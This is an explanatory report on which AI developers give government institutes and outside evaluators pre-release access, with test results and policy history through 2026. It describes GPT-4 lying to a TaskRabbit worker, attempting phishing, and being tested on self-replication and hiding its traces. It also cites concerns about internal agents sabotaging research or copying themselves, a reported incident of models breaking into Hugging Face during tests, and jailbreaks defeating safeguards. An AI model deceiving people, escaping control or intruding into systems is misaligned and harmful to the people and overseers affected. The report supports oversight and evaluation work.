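# Which AI developers let governments and outside evaluators test their models before release

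## Who tests AI models before release, and what developers promised in 2023

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outsider to test an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. These outsiders, called external evaluators, are government institutes and private organisations. The developers covered here are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Typically, the evaluator gets a connection to an unreleased model, runs its own tests for days or weeks, and tells the developer what it found. The developer then decides what to change and when to release the model. Some of the findings may appear in the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests and risks.

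Without outside testers, the developer is the only judge of its own product, and it has a financial interest in the result. Developers accept this point, at least in part. OpenAI's reasons for inviting outside testers include protection against "self-confirmation" and access to different methods (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025).

The timing of tests also matters, because before release a developer can still retrain a model or strengthen its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that should stop it from giving dangerous help). The British government's testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. After release, what the company can fix depends on how it released the model. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can patch or withdraw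 it, though some misuse may have happened by then. If the company has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download and alter a copy, and the company can't fix that copy later.

Some outside scrutiny does not involve hands-on testing. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines third-party evaluation broadly, as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organisation distinct from its developer. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published, OpenAI ran the hardest experiments itself, training the model further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It then asked outside evaluators to review the method and results, and changed the procedure after hearing from them. The review was useful, but the evaluators did not run their own experiments.

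### The testers

Six organisations, two public and four private, come up again and again.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Within about two years, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its staff test whether models can find and exploit software flaws, whether they can help with dangerous chemistry and biology, how much they can do without human direction, and whether they have skills that would let them evade human control. They also try to break developers' safeguards and study effects on society, such as political persuasion. Their methods range from exam-like questions to experiments with people. In one experiment, the institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared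 with those who had only the internet.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology ministry, DSIT (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office. It is less clear how much else changed. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, the institute would give up its focus on bias and free speech, while Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work "won't change". The institute's later trends report fits neither account fully, since its research areas leave out bias but still include persuasion and emotional reliance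 on chatbots.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, which Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes as an office for defining the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and the tone changed more sharply than in Britain. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre's new tasks included assessing rival countries' AI systems, looking for backdoors in them, and resisting foreign regulation of American technology. It continued its testing work, focusing on what the department called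 "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is an American nonprofit that began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took its present name that December. METR measures what AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can do without help, including AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might act against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would catch them. Donations mainly fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. UK AISI is one of its funders, so the public and private testers are not entirely separate.

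The remaining three have narrower specialities. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from the people in charge of it. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can attack computer systems. SecureBio works on biological risk, and its Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model handles practical problems in virus research. OpenAI has used the work of all three, citing Apollo's report on o1, Irregular's assessment of GPT-5, and SecureBio's virology test in its account of outside testing.

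None of the six can compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model. CAISI works through what the US Department of Commerce calls "voluntary agreements", and UK AISI is not a regulator. An evaluator that a developer turns away can still test the public version, but only once everyone else has access to it too. METR did this in 2025 with models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists both DeepSeek and Qwen with the note "no company involvement".

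People disagree about whether this lack of power is a defect. The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, has argued that UK AISI should not become a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Presumably, companies would show a regulator less. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He traced several of the evaluators' practical complaints, such as short testing periods and limited connections to the models, to that dependence. Both could be right, since goodwill may well help testers get access, but relying on it also makes them cautious about what they demand.

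### The first case: GPT-4 and Claude

The earliest arrangement of this kind predates both government institutes. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. This work is the first entry in METR's list of its own evaluations, dated 17 March 2023 and marked as a partnership with the developers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the GPT-4 tests in some detail, as part of a larger effort that drew on more than 50 outside experts in fields from chemistry to law.

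To test whether GPT-4 could keep running and copy itself without its developers, ARC connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing, and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then asked whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies, and make itself harder to stop. It broke this question into smaller tasks, including running a phishing attack (a deceptive message meant to extract information) against a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity, and hiring people online for small jobs.

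In one of these tasks, which became famous, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. Although the model lied successfully in this task, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating and gathering resources on their own.

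That result was weaker evidence than a reader might assume, as OpenAI openly acknowledged. ARC received several early versions of GPT-4 but never the one released to the public. The final version could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, which eased some of the limits that had held the earlier versions back. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model, or train it further on the task at hand, which might have brought out abilities that prompting alone did not. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a "reliable judgement", but it released GPT-4 before that work was done. METR has since said that it never meant to claim it had audited anything.

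The exercise showed that a developer could let outsiders test an unreleased model and publish what they found, including the unflattering results. But developers had no obligation to repeat it.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Three public texts tried to make outside testing an expectation. Governments announced all three, and none of them is law.

| Developers | White House, July 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
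|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI, xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | No | No | Yes |

The table shows the companies on each list when it was first announced. Amazon took part at Bletchley through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, and Google DeepMind was listed there separately from Google.

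On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Most of them already did in-house red-teaming, which means attacking their own models to find flaws. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the new step was that all seven agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

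In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, "drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases covered by the document. They also promised to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, models' control of physical equipment, self-replication (which ARC also examined), and societal risks such as discrimination.

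Where the commitments concern particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text names GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that marked that frontier. On a strict reading, a company that was catching up could release a model as capable as GPT-4 without outside testing and still keep its commitments.

The commitments left much else to the companies, including the choice of experts. The preamble refers to testing before a product reaches the public, but the numbered commitment on red-teaming sets no date, minimum period or level of access. It also does not specify whether the experts should have access to the final version, which ARC had lacked. Governments had no role in testing, and the companies agreed only to "engage closely" with them when sharing information about risks. PBS noted at the time that the commitments did not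 detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. White House officials presented the document as a "bridge to regulation", and the companies intended it to last until binding rules on the same issues took effect.

**The Bletchley statement.** Governments took on a role in testing models on 2 November 2023, when ten governments and the European Union met the companies in the table at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants acknowledged that developers and governments should assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed", and governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that external evaluations happen. Britain launched its institute the same day, with the first goal of having its tests ready for the next generation of models, some of which were due in 2024.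 A UK government press release described the outcome as a move away from leaving the judgement of safety "solely with the companies".

The commitments later called the "Bletchley pledges" are weaker than that name suggests. They come from a chair's statement, Britain's own summary of a meeting, which no company signed. The companies "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing, but none promised in the text to give anyone a model.

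In the statement, the governments spoke of evaluating models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments where appropriate. They preserved the right of other governments to protect their own citizens, and looked forward to sharing results with countries where a model would be used. But most of the companies taking part were American, and the statement gave the new British institute no right to test a model trained in California unless the company agreed. Which models to test, how early, with how much access, and what should happen after a bad result were all left to private negotiation.

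At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to more detailed commitments. They included companies from the United States, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France, Canada and China (Zhipu.ai). Four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. The framework would define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

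This is the strongest sentence in any of the three texts, but it gives outsiders little part. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, risk assessments should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent evaluators or the company's home government. The company sets the thresholds itself, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. Each company should also explain "how, if at all" outside parties take part in assessing its risks, so a company could comply by saying that none do.

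The same text also commits the companies to current best practice, including external red-teaming for severe threats. It calls for them to share with trusted parties, including their home governments, details that are too sensitive to publish. The wording is loose enough that a company could cite it to support a serious testing programme or to justify doing almost nothing. Under the written commitments, developers kept the decision to release their models in both 2023 and 2024. Whether each developer kept its promises depends on the access it actually gave.

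### Release to the public and use inside the company

The White House and Bletchley texts both focus on release or deployment, which can come months after training ends. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. A company can use a model internally, to write code or help with research, for weeks before an outside evaluator sees it, so even a test done before release can come after the model's first real use.

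METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing models only shortly before release is not enough. Testing just before sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, and can do so before it is released. Someone may steal the weights, employees may misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows exists, or an AI agent working inside the company may pursue aims that nobody gave it and sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. A test shortly before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late to prevent the other harms. METR compared powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which safety rules apply from the laboratory stage. It recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest,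 secure their weights earlier, and disclose more about unreleased models.

METR objected to treating unreleased models as safe, but it did not argue for abandoning tests before release. It acknowledged that these tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons, and called them "likely a necessary measure".

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without human direction while undergoing safety tests. Axios reported the breach as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, concluded that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable model with bad aims would do damage during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outsiders involved during training.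 Chan agreed that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring help, but he doubted that they solve the underlying problem of containing a system much smarter than the people who designed its containment.

The White House commitments tie external red-teaming to "major public releases" and do not cover internal use. The Bletchley statement uses "deployed" without defining it. Of the three texts, only the Seoul commitments include assessment before and during training, and they qualify this with "as appropriate".

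## How the UK and US institutes got access, developer by developer

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced at London Tech Week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to new models for work on safety and reducing risks, as Morrison reported for the New Statesman. Britain did not yet have an AI safety institute. The government launched UK AISI that November, building it out of an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Google DeepMind was the only company among the partners listed at the top of the government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

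After a company offers access, though, it and the institute still have to settle which model the testers will see, when, and for how long. A signed agreement doesn't prove that a test took place. Tests can also happen without a published agreement, so this section keeps the dates of signatures and tests separate.

### The first months after Bletchley

By February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing UK AISI to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short item in The Verge Today on a Financial Times report. No policy stopped a company from releasing a model that the institute had found risky. The institute had begun testing models that were already public, and it also had access to some unreleased ones, including Google's Gemini Ultra.

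UK AISI later confirmed that it had tested one frontier model before deployment around that time, but did not name it. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, had announced the test in the Budget early in 2024. The best guess is that the model was Gemini Ultra, because it is the only unreleased model that the press had linked to the institute.

In April 2024 Politico reported that developers had not provided most of the expected access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with UK AISI before deployment, and only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had just released Claude 3 without giving the institute any time to test it first. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, summarised the story in its newsletter and described Claude 3 as the most powerful model then available to the public.

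The companies gave different answers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A spokesperson for Meta argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations. Others at the companies worried that testers might leak trade secrets or that tests would delay releases.

Clark raised a practical objection, which Anthropic found a way round within months. Meta objected on principle, so better-organised tests would not have satisfied it. Its reply was also slightly odd, because Britain had no testing rule and was asking for voluntary access. The United States had by then signed an agreement to work with Britain on AI testing, which further weakened the idea that British tests conflicted with American policy.

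The Center for AI Safety took the episode as strong evidence that companies will not keep voluntary commitments that conflict with their business interests, and argued for legal requirements. Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had made a commitment at all. One suspected that Politico had garbled the story, since he had never seen a good source for the pledge.

Another reply concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement, and that the companies had gone against its spirit without violating any specific written commitment. It cited Sunak's statement at the Bletchley summit that governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. It also cited a press account of the speech, which reported that the companies had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave the Taskforce. The reply added that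 when Politico asked the companies about it, none was quoted as denying that they had agreed to anything.

That seems about right, given how little the Bletchley statement required of the companies. But the June 2023 announcement makes Anthropic and OpenAI look somewhat worse, because "early access" to new models is a more definite offer than anything in the Bletchley text. Sunak made the announcement, so the companies may have understood the offer more loosely. Meta was not among the three companies he named, so the case against it rests only on the Bletchley statement.

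Anthropic then changed its practice. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, about two months after the Politico story. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes a post from that August in which Clark confirmed the test, although he did not link it to the story. This appears to be the earliest British pre-release test for which a developer has publicly named the model.

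### The American agreements of August 2024

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, later CAISI) arranged access more formally. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind between the American government and AI companies. Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding, a document that records what two parties intend to do and usually cannot be enforced in court.

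Under the memoranda, the institute would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two sides would also jointly research how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The memoranda were much more concrete than the White House and Bletchley texts because they named the companies and the government body that would get the models. But NIST announced no minimum testing time, no definition of a "major" model and no power to delay a release.

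Access was still useful to the institutes after release, when anyone could use the model. In the technical report on their first joint test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they could reach firmer conclusions with more time and resources, and by monitoring a model under realistic conditions once it was in use. They planned more extensive tests after release, as far as their agreements with companies allowed.

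Under the agreements, US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. The two governments had formally agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together, and Clark said that Anthropic's work with the American institute would build on the earlier British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Britain had started testing first, but most of the companies were American. Joint testing let each institute check its methods against the other's and let a developer deal with both governments over the same model.

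### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first published joint test was of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released under the same name on 22 October 2024. The two institutes ran separate tests during what they called a limited period of access, and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. The findings became public on 19 November, four weeks after the model came out.

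The tests covered four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes compared the new model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, all of which people could already use. The comparison helps show what a release would change. If a new model is no better at hacking than those already available, releasing it probably adds little to what an attacker can do.

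In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The evaluators' software sent it a description of the task, a list of the tools it could use, and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed next step, such as a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record, and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. Depending on the task, the tools included a command line, the programming language Python, and software for taking apart compiled programs.

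Staff first ran a smaller practice set and read the results by hand, looking for set-up faults that might have held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and the virtual computers and ran the full tests. A model can fail a hacking task because a tool is broken, and an evaluator who doesn't notice will report that the model is harmless.

**Biology.** US AISI used questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. LAB-Bench also reports scores for human experts with PhD-level training. Without tools, the upgraded model scored well below the experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, the model beat the experts and the comparison models on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its results.

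US AISI tested the upgraded model on 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. The model solved 13 (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private. The answers to private challenges are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The upgraded model solved 36% of the challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, and the best comparison model solved 29%.

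**Software and AI development.** US AISI asked the model to improve the quality or speed of other machine-learning models and scored the results from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result). The model averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best comparison model. In the British tests, it was roughly level with the best comparison model on software engineering and clearly ahead on general reasoning.

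The safeguard tests produced the least favourable results. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and in most cases they worked. UK AISI also used its own jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards it tested. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes this as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. It adds that a developer may have further defences against misuse, so the result alone could not establish how risky the model was.

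Anthropic released the model after receiving the findings. Nothing in the arrangement prevented this, and the institutes had not asked for the power to block a release. They wrote that nobody should take their results as an indication of whether a system was "safe or appropriate for release". UK AISI has also said that its tests in general are not "government safety certificates".

The institutes listed several reasons for caution. They had tested a narrow set of abilities on a pre-release version of the model. They had also spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so someone with a larger budget might get more out of the model. Users would have much more time than the testers to find ways to improve its performance or defeat its safeguards. Because of these limits, the tests may have understated what the model could do. The institutes had also tuned their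 agent software particularly for the two versions of Claude, which could have made Claude look stronger relative to OpenAI's models than it was.

### The joint test of o1

The institutes next tested OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They again shared their results with the developer before the model's release, which was on 5 December 2024, and published their findings on 18 December. This time they compared the model with four others, the earlier three and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

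The exercise covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted in their technical report on o1 that the version they tested did not have all the protections OpenAI planned for the public version. They did not give this as the reason for leaving safeguards out, but they would have learned little about the finished protections by attacking unfinished ones.

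Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The cyber specialists read records of the model's attempts and gave their opinions on how realistic the challenges were and where the model was strong or weak, which a percentage score can't show.

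The version of o1 they tested often had problems calling tools and formatting its answers, so the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They ran the full set of tests, found that some problems remained, made more fixes and ran the tests again. They still warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

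US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 public hacking challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 solved 18 (45%), and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. This was the only area in which the institutes reported that o1 had abilities the comparison models lacked. The gap was smaller when averaged over single attempts, at 35% to 30%.

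The British hacking results are less clear, because the institutes published two different figures for o1. US AISI and UK AISI's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives o1's score on apprentice-level challenges as 36%, but the technical report gives it as 46%. Both give 46% for the best comparison model, so o1 was either ten points behind or level. On easier challenges, aimed at technical people without security expertise, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%.

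On multiple-choice biology questions, o1 performed about as well as the best comparison model. As with Claude, access to specialist software improved o1's results, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI again published none of its biology findings.

The scores below cover only the tests that were similar in both exercises. "Best other model" means the highest score in that exercise's comparison group.

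| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model, November 2024 | o1 | Best other model, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

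The figures from the two exercises don't match very well. The upgraded Claude scored 57% on improving machine-learning models in November, but the best score in December's comparison group of four models, which included it, was 49%. The best score among the same four models rose from 36% to 46% on apprentice-level hacking and from 47% to 58% on general reasoning. The models had presumably not changed much in a month, so differences in the agent software, the number of attempts or the choice of tasks are more likely explanations.

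Shifts of around ten points are as large as most of the gaps between models in the table. The institutes acknowledged that small differences might fall within the margin of error, and that their error bars for o1 did not capture the effect of changing the agent design. So the tests could support a broad finding, such as that o1 was roughly on a par with models already in use, but not a ranking of the models.

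### From two companies to five

Testing under the earlier agreements continued through the American institute's renaming in 2025. Both institutes examined safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed them, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Anthropic described this work as part of its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, so by then it had an agreement with the British institute as well as the American one.

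The British institute also kept its access when the models became more sensitive. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published findings six days after the announcement, whereas the results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 came out four weeks after that model's release.

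On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow government evaluation before a model becomes public, assessment after deployment, and other research.

CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the changes reflected instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The earlier partnerships were presumably those with Anthropic and OpenAI, since the institute had announced those in 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* instead describes the deals with the three new companies as renegotiated versions of earlier voluntary agreements. Some of these companies may have had unannounced arrangements before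 May 2026, but NIST called their agreements new.

The stated purpose had narrowed since 2024. The 2024 announcement with Anthropic and OpenAI was about AI safety across a range of risks, and it cited President Biden's executive order on AI. The 2026 announcement was about national security and making sure the government understood what AI systems could do and how the United States compared with its competitors. Companies would also get information they could use to improve their products voluntarily. The announcement gave CAISI no say over whether a model should be released.

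The agreements support testing in classified environments, meaning facilities approved for secret material. This probably lets evaluators draw on secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that they could not use on a company's ordinary servers. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested" in such environments, but NIST's wording is weaker and does not specify how much of the testing happens there.

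Second, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. When a model refuses a question about nerve agents, an evaluator can't tell whether it is able to answer. Removing the refusals lets evaluators measure that ability, but not how easily an ordinary user could get at it, which the jailbreak tests of 2024 were meant to measure.

Staff from other parts of government may join the evaluations, as they did with o1. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

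By the date of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that their developers had not released. The total may also include assessments after deployment and other research, since the sentence before it in the announcement covers these as well as testing before release. CAISI had recently examined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, and concluded that it lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. Testing had grown well beyond the two joint exercises of 2024, but NIST did not break the total down by developer, so it does not show whose models CAISI had seen before release.

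Microsoft welcomed its agreement, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said the work would "advance the science of AI testing and evaluation", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also approved and argued that the federal government should lead the evaluation of frontier models. Whether Microsoft reached a parallel arrangement with UK AISI on the same day is unconfirmed.

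The US agency that is party to these agreements has kept changing. By November 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and raised concerns about its independence. A company that agreed to share models with a technical standards agency may now be dealing more closely with the White House than it expected.

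### Meta and Amazon

After the May agreements, the New York Times described Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement to share models with the government. In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relays a Times report based on four anonymous sources. Meta had launched a new model, Muse Spark, in April.

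Meta did not repeat the argument about nationality that it had used against the British in 2024, which could hardly have applied to a request from its own government. It told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". It is unclear whether Meta has signed since.

Meta has since joined a separate arrangement with the White House, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The AI companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hiring an auditor does not give a government institute early access to a company's models, so the arrangement does not settle whether Meta has an agreement with CAISI.

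The one documented government test of a Meta model came after release. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B through three standard sets of questions. Meta had already published the model's weights, so the institutes did not need its permission. According to NIST, they wanted to learn how to carry out a test together and were not looking for new results about the model. They knew that two of the three question sets were probably too easy to tell strong models apart.

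Amazon's position is less clear. It took part at Bletchley, but it is not among the five companies NIST named in its 2024 and 2026 announcements. If Meta was the only major developer without an agreement in June 2026, either Amazon had signed one without announcing it or the Times did not count Amazon as a major developer. The second explanation seems more likely.

### The first tests, by developer

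In the table below, "documented" means the developer or an institute has confirmed the test. "Reported" means the entry is based on press accounts. "Unknown" means there is no clear public evidence either way. "CAISI" refers to the US institute under all its names.

| Developer | First UK AISI test before release | First CAISI test before release | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Documented: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released June 2024 | Documented: upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released October 2024 | August 2024 |
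| OpenAI | Documented: o1, released December 2024 | Documented: o1, released December 2024 | August 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Reported: access to Gemini Ultra by February 2024 | Reported: a model submitted by June 2026, name unknown | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Reported: a model submitted by June 2026, name unknown | May 2026 |
| xAI | Unknown | Reported: a model submitted by June 2026, name unknown | May 2026 |
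| Meta | Unknown; reportedly none by April 2024 | Unknown | Reportedly none by June 2026; unknown since |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The American entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are the weakest of those marked "reported" because they depend on an account in Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, of the same New York Times story about Meta. According to that account, these three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic had already submitted their latest models to CAISI. It does not name the models, and "submitted" could cover a model that was already public.

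Tests may also have taken place where the table lists "unknown". UK AISI has said that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and the model in its first pre-release test, in 2024, is still unconfirmed. CAISI's total includes unreleased models that it has not named.

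## The 2026 White House testing framework and the dispute over who tests first

When CAISI signed its new agreements in May 2026, American government testing still centred on a technical standards agency. Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, the job of deciding which models the government should review. The new process affected Britain in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. By mid-October the White House had reportedly dropped the request.

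### Executive Order 14409

The testing section of the White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about models that are good at hacking. Officials first build a classified benchmark to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. The NSA director then decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, who heads a White House cybersecurity office, and several other officials. A model that has crossed it is called a "covered frontier model".

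The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

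The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. The Department of Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI, the NIST centre that had been testing models for two years. The order also leaves unclear who tests a model once a developer hands it over, because it refers only to "the Federal Government".

In the White House text, the 30-day period comes before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. Many press accounts describe it instead as a period before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a two-day review would comply with the order. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, officials had earlier considered a 90-day review.

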